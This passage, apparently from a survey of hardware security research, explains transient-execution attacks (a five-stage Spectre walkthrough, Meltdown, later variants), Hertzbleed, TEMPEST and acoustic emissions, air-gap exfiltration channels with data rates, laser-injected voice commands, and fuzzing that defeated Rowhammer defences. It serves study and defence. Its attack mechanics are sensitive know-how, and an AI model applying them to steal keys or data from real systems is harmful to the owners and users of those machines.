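Processors also save time by predicting which instructions they will need. Programs constantly reach branches, where the next instruction depends on a condition, and the data needed to check that condition may still be on its way from main memory. The processor predicts the result from the outcomes of earlier branches, saves its current state and continues along the predicted path instead of waiting for the data. It keeps the results if the prediction was right, and otherwise restores the saved state and takes the other path. According to Hill and colleagues, Intel's Skylake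 processors can have 224 instructions in progress at once.

Transient execution is work that a processor does on a guess and then discards. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) observe in *Spectre Attacks* that people had assumed this work did not affect security because the processor undoes its results.

### Spectre, stage by stage

The processor does not undo everything, and Spectre depends on what it leaves behind. Imagine a program that stores a short list and looks up whichever entry a user requests, after checking that the requested position is within the list. An attack on it has five stages:

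1. The attacker makes several valid requests, and the branch predictor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position far beyond the end of the list, where a secret byte happens to be stored. The length of the list is not in the cache, so the check has to wait. The processor guesses that the request is valid and reads the secret.
3. Still on the wrong path, the program uses the secret byte to choose which of 256 other locations to read, one for each value a byte can have. The processor copies that location into the cache.
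4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the secret and everything it calculated from it, but leaves the cache as it is.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 locations. The fast one gives the value of the secret byte.

The victim program contains no mistake, and its check works every time. But it must contain code that behaves as in stages 2 and 3, which an attacker cannot count on finding. Horn (2018), writing for Google's Project Zero, had not found an exploitable example in existing software. Horn's attack on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, instead supplied the code through eBPF, which lets users give the kernel small programs to run.

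In a second form of Spectre, the attacker misleads the part of the processor that predicts where a jump will go. This predictor identifies jumps by only part of their addresses, so jumps in the attacker's program can influence its predictions for jumps in the victim's program. The victim then briefly runs the wrong piece of its own code, which the attacker chose because it leaks data.

Kocher and colleagues confirmed that Spectre worked on processors from Intel and AMD and on several Arm-based phone chips. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the browser running it. Chrome had made its timer imprecise to discourage timing attacks, so the researchers made a second part of the program count continuously and used the count as a clock.

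### Meltdown

Meltdown leaves the same kind of trace in the cache but needs neither a branch prediction nor a victim program with suitable code. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's address space and mark it as off limits. On Linux and OS X, that region gave access to all the computer's physical memory. If a program tried to read it, vulnerable processors raised an error slightly late. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found in *Meltdown* that the instructions after the forbidden read could use the secret value and leave a trace of it in the cache before the processor discarded their results.

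This was a narrower flaw than Spectre. Lipp and colleagues demonstrated it on Intel processors, and Hill and colleagues later listed some Apple, Arm and IBM designs as vulnerable to attacks of this type. But it was faster and easier to use, as the rates in the original publications show. The last column is calculated from those rates and excludes any preparation.

| Attack | Memory read | Rate | Time for one gigabyte |
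|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre, misled check | Same program | 10 KB/s | 28 hours |
| Spectre, misled check | Linux kernel | 2 KB/s | 6 days |
| Spectre, misled jump | Host, from a virtual machine | 1.5 KB/s | 8 days |
| Meltdown, handling each error | Kernel | 123 KB/s | 2.3 hours |
| Meltdown, suppressing errors | Kernel | 503 KB/s | 33 minutes |

The first rate is from Kocher and colleagues, the next two are from Horn, and the Meltdown rates are from Lipp and colleagues, who misread at most 0.03% of the data. Passwords and cryptographic keys are rarely more than a few thousand bytes long, so even the slowest of these attacks is fast enough to steal one once the attacker knows where to look.

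### A leak made of documented parts

Spectre exploits caches and branch predictors, which are digital circuits that work as designed throughout the attack. Anyone with the processor's full design could reproduce the attack in a simulation that contained only bits and clock ticks. Thompson's circuit and Rowhammer, by contrast, rely on electrical effects that such a simulation would leave out.

Intel had described the relevant behaviour in its manuals. Horn quotes passages stating that the processor can load data before earlier branches are resolved, and that data may enter the cache even though the program never properly accessed it.

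The instruction set, a higher-level design model that programmers rely on, omits this behaviour. It is a published description of what each instruction does, and traditionally it does not specify how long anything takes. Hill and colleagues trace this convention to IBM's System/360 of 1964. The convention let the same software run on many different machines. It also left engineers free to make processors faster in any way that preserved the results, so a processor vulnerable to Spectre is still correct by this standard.

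Digital designers leave out electrical noise too, but only after setting margins to contain it. Nobody had set a limit on how much information timing could reveal. Hill and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as treating speculation as a "black box" that an attacker could not observe. (Later researchers have tried to write the missing promises into contracts between hardware and software.)

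Spectre still counts as a hidden affordance, because the programmer's design model leaves out how long a read takes. It shows that people can overlook a consequence of machinery they designed and documented themselves, but it is poor evidence about unexplored physics.

### When the clock depends on the data

Hertzbleed, an attack announced in 2022, depends much more directly on physics. Cryptographers had responded to attacks like Kocher's by writing constant-time code, which performs the same steps and reads the same memory locations whatever the key is. Such code should take the same number of clock cycles every time, but the length of a cycle can change, and Hertzbleed exploits this.

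Wang and Paccagnella explain in a talk on *Hertzbleed* that the power a processor draws varies slightly with the data it handles. Modern processors adjust their clock frequency according to their power use, so under certain conditions the data affects how long a program takes to run. The adjustments happen over milliseconds, which is slow enough to detect from another computer across a network.

Each pair of values changes the power only slightly. In the *Hertzbleed* paper, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues enlarged this difference in an attack on SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They chose inputs that made a single bit of the key determine whether the computer then performed many thousands of high-power or low-power operations. This let them recover the whole key from a constant-time version of SIKE. The official page, *Hertzbleed Attack*, reports that Intel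 considers all its processors affected and that AMD lists several of its own as affected.

A simulation made of bits and clock ticks would not show this leak, because it does not model power and treats every tick as equally long. Attackers had used power consumption to extract keys since the late 1990s, but they normally had to attach measuring equipment to the device or place it nearby. The chip makers had also designed the frequency control deliberately. The new discovery was that this control makes power consumption affect running time, which attackers can measure remotely.

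### Warnings, a negative result and several reports

People had written about parts of the Spectre and Meltdown problem long before 2018. The US Department of Defense addressed side channels in general in its security criteria of 1983 to 1985. Hackaday (2018) reports that Trammell Hudson found a paper from the early 1990s warning that fetching data into a cache might carry information across the privilege boundaries that separate ordinary programs from the operating system. In a 1996 paper, Kocher warned that cache hits could expose several ciphers.

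By 2016, researchers were very close to discovering Spectre and related attacks. That August, Fogh and Gruss showed in *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR* that instructions for loading data into the cache early could reveal where the kernel was in memory, but not its contents. Daniel Genkin, who later co-wrote the Spectre paper, told Knowledge at Wharton that the idea behind the attack was already "floating around" in 2016, but that none of the group understood what it implied.

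Jann Horn discovered both flaws in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018), and told Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June. The companies kept the report secret. On 28 July Anders Fogh, who did not know about it, published an attempt to read kernel memory using the method that Meltdown would use. Fogh found that the processor carried on after a forbidden read and that its discarded work left a trace in the cache. But the value he read appeared to be zero rather than the secret, so he reported a negative result. He still called the two positive findings a "Pandora's box" and "truly bad news" for security.

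Lipp and colleagues later found that Meltdown works only if the next instruction uses the forbidden value before the processor replaces it with zero. Their version tries again whenever it reads a zero. Fogh's attempt may have failed because the processor he tested replaced the value first.

The remaining reports reached Intel by December 2017. Gruber (2018) quotes Andy Greenberg's *Wired* article, which says Intel told a team at Graz University of Technology that they were the fourth to report the new class of attack within a few months. Kocher, who had also reported it, called this "a crazy coincidence".

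### Ripe, or hidden for two decades

One explanation is that anyone who looked in the right area would have found the flaw by then. Fogh supports this view in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), on the blog cyber.wtf, comparing processor research to mapping an unknown world. Everyone starts from the same published map, sees the same frontier and tends to take the same paths. Fogh traces the real foundation for Meltdown to the work on cache side channels around 2005.

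The reports were also less independent than one might assume from their number. The Graz team had proposed a Linux patch called KAISER to protect the kernel's location in memory. Horn was among those who discussed it, in a mailing-list reply of 5 May 2017. The team then noticed that large companies were working hard to get the patch into Linux. According to the Taipei Times, Michael Schwarz and the others in Graz concluded that the companies must be hurrying to fix a much bigger flaw in secret. The team found Meltdown themselves, but they had good reason to suspect that a flaw existed.

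The other explanation focuses on how long the flaw lasted. Hackaday points out that roughly twenty years passed between the first warning and a working attack. Processor makers had the complete designs and a strong interest in finding such a flaw first. Even in 2016 and 2017, Genkin's group had the idea but did not see its importance, and Fogh ran nearly the right experiment without success.

The two explanations fit different periods. Before about 2005, the methods for reading secrets out of a cache were poorly developed, so the flaw was hard to find, and twenty years overstates how long people missed something obvious. The necessary parts were then public for about twelve years before anyone found it. Once a few specialists began asking what discarded work leaves behind, they needed only a year or so to find the flaw. Few people had considered that question earlier, since the people who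 designed processors and the people who studied side channels were mostly different groups. Hill and colleagues say that many computer architects had regarded side channels as at most a modest concern outside government.

The attacks were therefore not modelled, although people had warned of the general danger in writing. Each part of the attacks was documented, but nobody seems to have foreseen the particular combination until about 2016.

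### The fixes and what they cost

KAISER stops Meltdown almost completely, although the Graz team designed it for another purpose. It removes nearly all the kernel's memory from the address space of ordinary programs, so there is nothing for a forbidden read to fetch. Linux, Windows and OS X adopted versions of it, known as page table isolation. Intel fixed the late permission check in newer processors.

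Spectre is harder to fix because it exploits prediction in general. Programmers first protected the misled check by inserting an instruction that makes the processor wait for the result. A wait for main memory lasts about 200 cycles, during which a Skylake processor could have had up to 224 instructions under way. Hill and colleagues report that this significantly slowed some workloads, so programmers have largely switched to a faster method. The processor may still guess, but the program keeps the requested position within the list even when the guess is wrong. Someone has to find each place in the software that needs this protection, with help from automated tools.

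One fix for misled jumps is to clear or restrict the predictor when the processor switches between programs or enters the kernel. Another, called retpoline, replaces the vulnerable jumps with return instructions, which take a program back to where it was before and use a different predictor.

Hill and colleagues describe these slowdowns in words rather than percentages. No single percentage would fit, because page table isolation slows a program that constantly calls the operating system much more than one that rarely does. They conclude that no simple change solves all the problems without a significant loss of performance, and they conjecture that a processor with no speculation at all would struggle to compete. Another leak arose because operating systems, to run faster, delayed saving the numbers one program had left in the processor, and the processor could leak them to the next program.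 Saving the numbers at once prevents this and is often faster on modern processors.

### New variants in 2025 and 2026

Hill and colleagues listed twelve attacks of this family known by October 2018. One of them, NetSpectre, works over a network without running any code on the victim's computer, but it leaks less than one bit a minute. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues noted in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* that more ad hoc defences than attacks had appeared. New attacks have kept defeating those defences.

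*TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, recounts one such sequence on AMD processors. Retpoline relied on return instructions, and the Retbleed attack showed that attackers could make the processor mispredict these too. AMD then sent all the kernel's returns through a single protected one. The Inception attack bypassed this by corrupting the return predictor, so AMD added a step that sets a safe prediction immediately before each return.

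Trujillo and Yan's own 2026 attack uses the gap of a few instructions between that step and the return. An ordinary program can schedule a timer interrupt, which makes the processor pause and run other code. If the interrupt falls in the gap, the attacker can corrupt the predictor again. On AMD's Zen 2 processors with the latest defences, the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with about 92% accuracy. Reading a gigabyte at that rate would take nearly six years, but in five of ten attempts the researchers located the file containing the administrator's scrambled password, which took 18 minutes. AMD planned a patch. Intel said its existing guidance covers the technique, and Arm said it does not actively protect against this kind of leak.

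Three attacks from 2025 also bypassed existing protection:

- Training Solo misleads the predictor using only branches inside the kernel, so separating the kernel's predictions from those of other programs does not stop it.
- Branch Privilege Injection exploits a delay in how Intel processors update their predictors, which lets an ordinary program influence predictions for the kernel.
- Chimera, described in *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025), crosses privilege boundaries with every Spectre defence switched on.

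In August 2026, researchers showed that Spectre also affects commercial processors based on the open RISC-V instruction set. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that processors from SiFive and T-Head are vulnerable to all the major variants. The researchers read Linux kernel memory on one of them at 338 bytes a second. Defences written for other processors do not carry over directly, so these newer designs were open to the same attacks but lacked the years of patches.

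A month later the research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, an attack that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). It targets just-in-time compilers, the parts of browsers, language systems and the kernel that turn programs into machine instructions as the programs run. Underhill (2026) reports in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* that the attack can obtain a Linux administrator's scrambled password within minutes.

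Not all of these attacks are new discoveries about hardware. *SpecIBT* (2026), which presents a formally verified defence, attributes many failures to programming mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and unclear or optimistic assumptions about what an attacker can do. Trujillo and Yan's attack exploited one such assumption. Several defences relied on nobody being able to interfere after the processor cleaned its predictor and before it used it.

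### Evidence of use in real attacks

The leak rates given here all come from researchers' demonstrations. Intel's security announcement *TONTOU* (2026) states that the company has not observed a real-world, end-to-end attack on its processors, but the statement covers only the technique described by Trujillo and Yan.

Some demonstrations also assume that the attacker has more access than a real one would. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* criticises earlier work on cloud computers in which the attacker had already installed malicious software on the host. Such an attacker has little need for Spectre. The article credits VMScape, a newer attack from ETH Zurich, with addressing this problem.

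For Spectre, even more than for Rowhammer, a lack of reported victims would be weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because a Spectre attack only reads data and leaves the victim's files and programs unchanged.

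## Getting data out of computers with no network connection

A program that has read a secret through Spectre still has to get it to the attacker, usually over a network. Organisations with very sensitive data therefore keep some computers air-gapped, meaning disconnected from every outside network. These computers still give off radio waves, sound, light and heat, and any of these can carry data out.

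A computer can leak data through a side channel just by doing its normal work, without any tampering. Malicious software already on the computer can also send data through a covert channel, a path not meant for communication. The distinction matters because an attacker has to break into the isolated computer before using a covert channel. Butler Lampson first described covert channels in 1973. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for brain-computer devices, also distinguishes between the two kinds of channel.

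### A spike on a distant oscilloscope

*TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, traces the discovery of such leaks to the Second World War, when the US Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages with a Bell Telephone mixing device, the 131-B2. During a test at a Bell laboratory, a researcher happened to notice that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the device stepped. By studying the spikes, he could read the message it was encrypting.

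The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 24 metres across the road from a Signal Corps cryptographic centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Bell then built a version with shielding and electrical filters, but the enclosure trapped heat and made the machine hard to maintain. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control an area about 30 metres across around their communications centres. After the war the people involved left and the files were scattered or destroyed, so later engineers did not know about the leak, even though it had been carefully measured. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 on the same model and read messages a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

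The agency's staff then examined all the other cipher machines and found that every one radiated. New rules required stations either to control the area within 200 feet (61 metres) or to run at least ten teleprinters at once, so that their signals would mask one another. The distance was based on the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain, not on any measurement of what was safe.

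Partial fixes often left a readable signal. Engineers modified teleprinters to produce one spike per character instead of five, but the size of the spike still varied with the character, so analysts could read the text quickly. Sound also leaked information. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil a recording, but soundproofing a room with acoustic tiles made eavesdropping easier because it removed echoes.

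The NSA gave the whole problem the cover name TEMPEST and kept its countermeasures secret.

### Reading a screen with a television

In 1985 Van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company's research laboratory, showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that computer screens could be read from a distance with an ordinary television. Until then, people outside the defence world had generally believed that this kind of eavesdropping needed very sophisticated equipment.

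The monitors of the time drew a picture line by line, as televisions did, and amplified the video signal to several hundred volts. Some of that signal escaped as radio waves that closely resembled a television broadcast. The waves lacked only the timing pulses that mark the start of each line and picture, so the image drifted across the receiving television's screen. Van Eck supplied the pulses with an add-on circuit costing about $15.

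On a test site, the television showed a clear picture from about 50 metres away, or 10 metres if the monitor had a metal case. Van Eck estimated that a better aerial and a stronger part of the signal would extend the maximum distance to about 1 kilometre, or 200 metres with a metal case. In February 1985 he also tried the method in London with the BBC, from a van with a 10-metre mast. It worked on screens inside buildings, and although many people watched, nobody asked what the team was doing.

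All the monitors that Van Eck tested met the proposed limits on radio interference. Engineers therefore knew about the emissions, but they had set the limits to protect radio and television reception, and a signal too weak to interfere with a neighbour's television can still be strong enough to read. The Dutch radio authorities had already received complaints from people whose televisions accidentally showed data from a nearby travel agency.

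Some flat-panel displays are at least as vulnerable to eavesdropping as older cathode-ray tubes, according to *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*. HDMI cables also leak a signal, but they carry the picture in a digital code, so equipment designed for analog signals produces images that are hard to read. In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to reconstruct the picture from this leaked signal. Their system cut the share of wrongly read characters by more than 60 percentage points compared with earlier available systems.

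### Keys from the whine of a laptop

Many computers make a faint high-pitched noise because some of their electronic components vibrate. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, used this noise to recover a full 4,096-bit secret key within an hour from a laptop running GnuPG, a popular encryption program. The attack worked with an ordinary phone beside the computer or a more sensitive microphone 4 metres away (abstract quoted in Schneier 2013, *Acoustic Cryptanalysis*).

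A common microphone records frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, while the processor runs at billions of cycles a second, so no recording can follow individual operations. The attackers got round this by choosing the encrypted messages that the laptop had to decrypt. With the right messages, one bit of the key affected the computation for long enough that the microphone could pick up the effect. Hertzbleed later used much the same method to enlarge a small difference in power. Besides recording sound, the researchers measured a similar leak in the voltage of the computer's metal case, which an attacker with suitable equipment could pick up by touching the case with a bare hand.

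### Malware that signals on purpose

Someone listening to a side channel is limited to what the computer happens to emit, but malicious software on the computer can repeat a message, slow it down or add checks for errors. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev has demonstrated many ways for software to send data like this. In most of them, a program switches some part of the computer between two states, and a nearby receiver reads the changes as bits.

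**Radio.** Moving data in and out of memory causes rapid voltage changes in the wiring, which gives off radio waves. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) sent data by alternating bursts of memory activity with pauses. A software-defined radio (a general-purpose receiver controlled by software) picked up 1,000 bits a second at 3 metres, with 2% to 4% of them wrong. At 7 metres it received 100 bits a second without errors. BitJabber, which also uses radio waves from memory, is much faster but works only within 3 metres.

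The attacker normally needs a receiver in or near the building. AirHopper (Guri and colleagues, 2014) used the FM radio in a phone. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a video cable emit signals in the format of LoRa, a long-range radio standard that many sensors use. Commercial LoRa receivers, which are already installed in many places, could pick up these signals from up to 87.5 metres away, even while the monitor was off.

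**Magnetic fields.** A processor draws more current when it works harder, which changes the magnetic field around it. Guri's MAGNETO varies the processor's workload, and the magnetic sensor in a nearby phone detects the changes in the field. Low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves.

**Sound.** In *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025), a computer's speakers play two tones too high for most people to hear, and an infected smartwatch on someone's wrist records them. With laptop speakers, 5 bits a second arrived without errors at every distance up to 9 metres. At 50 bits a second the results were erratic, with every bit wrong at 8 metres and none wrong at 9. Most of the reported error rates are multiples of 1/24, which suggests each comes from a single short message, so they are only rough.

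Removing microphones and speakers does not fully prevent data from leaking through sound. MOSQUITO turns ordinary speakers or headphones into microphones, and *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) produces sound from the pixels of a screen.

**Light.** Malware can send data to a camera by blinking the indicator lights on keyboards, disk drives and network equipment, or by changing a screen's brightness. In *SPECTER* (unrelated to Spectre), Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) sent one bit a second through the visible state of a USB mouse by switching it on and off. They also signalled to a phone plugged into the computer by starting and stopping its charging. Both methods can produce visible changes or notifications, so they suit an unattended room.

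**Heat.** BitWhisper sends data between two computers standing side by side. One runs a heavy workload to warm up, and the other's temperature sensors detect the change. Since both machines can heat up and measure temperature, data can travel in either direction.

PowerHammer sends data through a computer's power lines by varying the processor's workload, which changes how much current the computer draws. A sensor on the electrical wiring measures the changes.

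The table lists the figures researchers have reported. The time to send a 4,096-bit key is calculated from the highest rate in each row.

| Carrier | Channel | Receiver | Distance | Bits per second | Time for key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | BitJabber | Software-defined radio | Under 3 m | 100,000–300,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| Radio | TEMPEST-LoRa | Commercial LoRa receiver | Up to 87.5 m | Up to 21,600 | 0.2 seconds |
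| Radio | RAMBO, fast | Software-defined radio | 3 m | 1,000 | 4 seconds |
| Radio | RAMBO, slow | Software-defined radio | 7 m | 100 | 41 seconds |
| Radio | AirHopper | Phone with FM radio | 7–22 m | 100–480 | 9 seconds |
| Power line | PowerHammer | Current sensor | Along the wiring | 10 or 1,000 | 4 seconds |
| Sound | MOSQUITO | Speakers or headphones | Up to 8 m | 10–166 | 25 seconds |
| Sound | SmartAttack | Smartwatch | Up to 9 m | 5–50 | 82 seconds |
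| Magnetic field | MAGNETO | Phone's magnetic sensor | Nearby | Up to 5 | 14 minutes |
| Light | SPECTER, mouse | Observer or camera | Line of sight | 1 | 68 minutes |
| USB power | SPECTER, charging | Phone on a cable | Length of the cable | 0.2–0.25 | 4.6 hours |
| Heat | BitWhisper | Temperature sensor | 0.4 m | 0.0003–0.002 | 3 weeks |

The highest rate in a row usually does not apply at the longest distance. The experiments also differ in equipment and in how many errors they tolerate, so small differences between rows mean little.

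These rates are fast enough for keys and passwords but slow for files. At 1,000 bits a second, a 4,096-bit key takes about four seconds to send and a gigabyte takes about 93 days. A key may still be very valuable despite its small size, because it can unlock many encrypted files that the attacker has already copied elsewhere.

### How capacity falls with distance

Better encoding can improve these rates only up to a limit. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data through a noisy channel with as few errors as they like:

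$$C = B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the capacity in bits per second, $B$ is the bandwidth (the width of the range of frequencies used) in hertz, and $S/N$ is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. The formula assumes random noise spread evenly across those frequencies.

In the *RAMBO* tests, Guri measured the signal-to-noise ratio at several distances. The ratio is normally given in decibels, and each 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. The capacities below assume a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz, chosen only for illustration.

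| Distance | Signal-to-noise ratio | $S/N$ | Capacity (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 38 dB | 6,310 | 12,600 |
| 1 m | 30 dB | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 m | 22 dB | 158 | 7,300 |
| 5 m | 15 dB | 32 | 5,000 |
| 7 m | 8 dB | 6.3 | 2,900 |

At 7 metres, for example, the capacity is $1{,}000 \times \log_2(1 + 6.3) \approx 2{,}900$ bits a second. Between half a metre and 7 metres, the signal-to-noise ratio falls a thousandfold, but the capacity falls by a factor of only 4.4 because of the logarithm. Once the signal is weaker than the noise, capacity drops almost in proportion to the signal. A further thousandfold fall in the ratio would reduce the capacity to about 9 bits a second.

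Guri's actual rate fell faster than this, from 1,000 bits a second at 3 metres to 100 at 7. Simple on-off signalling falls far short of the theoretical limit when the signal is weak, so a better code could probably increase the rate, though no code could exceed the limit. To raise the limit itself, an attacker would need a stronger signal, less noise or more bandwidth. A defender can change the same three quantities to lower it (shielding, for instance, reduces $S$).

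### Signals that travel inward

An attacker may also want to send new instructions to malware behind an air gap. Researchers have done this with infrared light aimed at a camera, at 100 bits a second over 130 metres, and with a laser aimed at an indicator light, at 18,200 bits a second over 25 metres. Both methods need a clear line of sight and a part that happens to respond to light.

Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, showed that small computing devices with no radio can receive radio signals. The copper tracks on the circuit board act as aerials, as they did in Layzell's evolved radio. Imperfections in the chip's input circuits turn the fast radio signal into a slower-changing voltage that the chip's analog-to-digital converter can measure.

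The researchers used an automated search to find the best settings. For each available input on two of the devices, they tried 64 configurations and 81 radio frequencies, comparing the readings with the transmitter on and off. All 14 devices they tested, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone, were sensitive to radio signals. An ordinary development board received 1,000 bits a second over 20 metres, even without a line of sight. Engineers had long known that radio waves disturb such circuits, but they had treated this as interference to suppress.

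This method still requires the attacker's code on the device, but a microphone can accept an unintended input without any malware. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) pointed a laser at the microphones of voice-controlled devices and varied its brightness in step with a recording of a spoken command. The microphones registered the light as sound, and the devices carried out the commands.

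All 17 voice-controlled devices tested were vulnerable to commands sent by laser. A 5-milliwatt laser, the legal maximum for a laser pointer in the United States, controlled a Google Home speaker from 110 metres away, the longest distance the test corridor allowed. Phones were harder to control, and two of the three tested responded only within 5 metres, even to a 60-milliwatt laser. The attack needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aiming, but it works through a closed window. Because many of the devices did not check who was speaking, an attacker could use them to open a garage door or unlock a house.

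The researchers considered whether light was creating a current in the microphone's amplifier chip, as it had in earlier attacks on electronics, or making the thin diaphragm beside the chip vibrate. After they covered the chip with opaque resin, only light on the diaphragm still had an effect.

In *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena*, Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025) separated the causes of the response to laser light by testing eight microphones with lasers of different colours, partly in a vacuum chamber. Blue light mainly heats the diaphragm, which warms the air next to it. As the laser's brightness varies, the air expands and contracts and pushes on the diaphragm, as sound does. This heating effect was the main cause in seven of the eight microphones. Infrared light mostly creates a current in the chip, and in six of the eight microphones, the resulting signal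 was 2 to 100 times as strong as the one from heating.

Alexander Graham Bell discovered in 1880 that light can produce sound in this way. The microphones' specifications didn't mention the effect, and security researchers were surprised that it could be used to give commands. Researchers were able to explain it after a few years of careful measurement, unlike the effect in Thompson's circuit.

### What spies have used

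Governments have used unintended emissions for espionage. According to the former MI5 scientist Peter Wright, British intelligence failed to break the French diplomatic cipher in 1960, then noticed that the encrypted traffic contained a faint second signal carrying the original text. The NSA describes a hidden aerial found in 1962 about 30 metres from a US cryptographic centre in Japan. It was gone by the next day. In 1964, US officials discovered more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, along with a metal grid buried above the communications area. These finds suggest eavesdropping on machines, but they don't show what the listeners obtained.

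By contrast, the security company ESET (2021) found no case of actual or suspected deliberate signalling across an air gap through a covert physical channel such as radio, sound or heat. It reviewed all 17 known sets of malicious software built to breach air-gapped networks, some of them made 15 years apart. All were designed for espionage and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET mentions alleged sightings of covert channels, but nobody had publicly analysed and confirmed one.

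In the more elaborate systems, malware on an internet-connected computer copies itself onto a USB drive when someone plugs one in. The drive infects the isolated computer when somebody uses it there, and later carries stolen files back. All the systems could send data out, and about half could also bring in commands. Guri cites one later case, also involving infected USB drives, that Kaspersky reported in August 2023 and attributed to the espionage group APT31.

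The attackers in ESET's review had little reason to try the more exotic channels. They had already got in using USB drives, which could carry gigabytes and did not need a receiver within a few metres. A radio channel would have added equipment and risk and carried data much more slowly. Their choice shows that USB drives were better for stealing files, but it does not show how well a radio channel would work outside a laboratory at a site where USB drives were unavailable.

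Such sites may exist. Staat and colleagues point out that an attacker often cannot reuse the original way in. Someone who tampers with a device before delivery, for example, may get only one chance, and defenders can close a route once they know about it. An attacker who cannot get back in and needs only a key could find even a slow channel useful. Most of the channels in the table would be nearly useless for copying files in bulk, even if USB drives were not an option.

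The review may also have missed cases. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send over the internet, and an air-gapped computer cannot send these reports. Several of the 17 systems ran for years before anyone exposed them. Investigators can also obtain a USB drive with the malware still on it, whereas a radio transmission leaves nothing behind unless somebody records it.

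ESET advises organisations to block the USB techniques that attackers are known to use before worrying about theoretical channels. The evidence supports this advice, but as more organisations follow it, attackers will be less able to rely on USB, which has been easy enough that they have not needed the other channels.

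## Automated search for hardware flaws

Staat and colleagues used an automated search to find the settings that turned circuit boards into radio receivers. Since about 2020, researchers have built similar programs to look for flaws in memory chips and processors whose makers keep the internal design secret. Most of these programs are fuzzers, which run many generated inputs and keep those that produce unexpected behaviour.

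They all repeat roughly the same loop:

1. Generate a test, such as a short random program or a series of memory accesses.
2. Run it on the real device.
3. Measure the effect, for example by counting flipped bits or timing an instruction.
4. Keep the test if the result looks odd, then generate another.

A guided search uses the results of earlier tests to choose what to test next, while a blind search ignores them. Thompson's genetic algorithm was a guided search because high-scoring circuits left more offspring.

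Step 4 is harder for hardware than for ordinary software. A faulty program often crashes, but a memory chip that loses a bit or a processor that leaks a secret usually keeps running. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as odd, and that decision is much of what humans contribute.

### Gaps in the Rowhammer defences

In *TRRespass*, Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) began with 42 recent DDR4 memory modules that no known hammering method could disturb. Each module has a small chip that stores its specifications, including how many times a program can open a row before neighbouring rows lose data. On most of the 42 modules, the manufacturer had set this number to "unlimited".

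The researchers first studied how the built-in defence selects which rows to protect. They connected modules to an FPGA that let them control every command. The defence acts during refreshes, so they could switch it off by withholding the refresh commands. By comparing where bits flipped under different conditions, they learned that the defence tracks only a limited number of rows, and that which rows it protects may depend on when rows are accessed and on their addresses.

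They then wrote a fuzzer that varied only two things at random: how many rows to hammer and where those rows were. Simple arithmetic limited the first. A module can open about 1.4 million rows between refreshes, and the researchers wanted at least 50,000 openings for each hammered row, which leaves room for

$$\frac{1{,}400{,}000}{50{,}000} = 28 \text{ rows}$$

The fuzzer used no details of any particular module's defence. It ran for more than six hours on each module and flipped bits on 13 of the 42, including 11 with the "unlimited" specification. A simplified version also flipped bits on 5 of 13 phones. Frigo and colleagues caution that the remaining modules may not be immune, since a better search strategy might flip bits on them too.

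Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues developed such a strategy in *BLACKSMITH*. All previously published attacks had opened every hammered row equally often, so a defence that looks for the busiest rows could easily spot them. Uneven hammering is harder to detect, but there are far more ways to do it. The researchers calculated that there are more than $10^{23447}$ ways to spread 10,000 rounds of hammering over the time between two refreshes of a row, compared with about $10^{542}$ possibilities in Thompson's search space.

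Random choice alone had limited success in this search space. In early trials on 40 DDR4 modules, the researchers ran three kinds of search for six hours each. Uniform hammering of the TRRespass type flipped bits on 14 modules, fully random hammering on 15, and a mixture of the two on 11. On half the modules, none of the three flipped any bits.

The researchers then experimented on two modules and found that success depended on the order in which the attack opened the rows, how regularly it returned to them, and how intensively it hammered them each time. They rebuilt the fuzzer to vary these properties directly, and the new version flipped bits on all 40 modules and on 16 of 19 low-power chips. After analysing the defence in one of the resistant low-power devices by hand, they found settings that worked there too.

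Both versions generated their tests at random. The main difference was that people had worked out which features were worth varying, though longer runs may also account for some of the improvement on the 40 modules.

### Timing leaks

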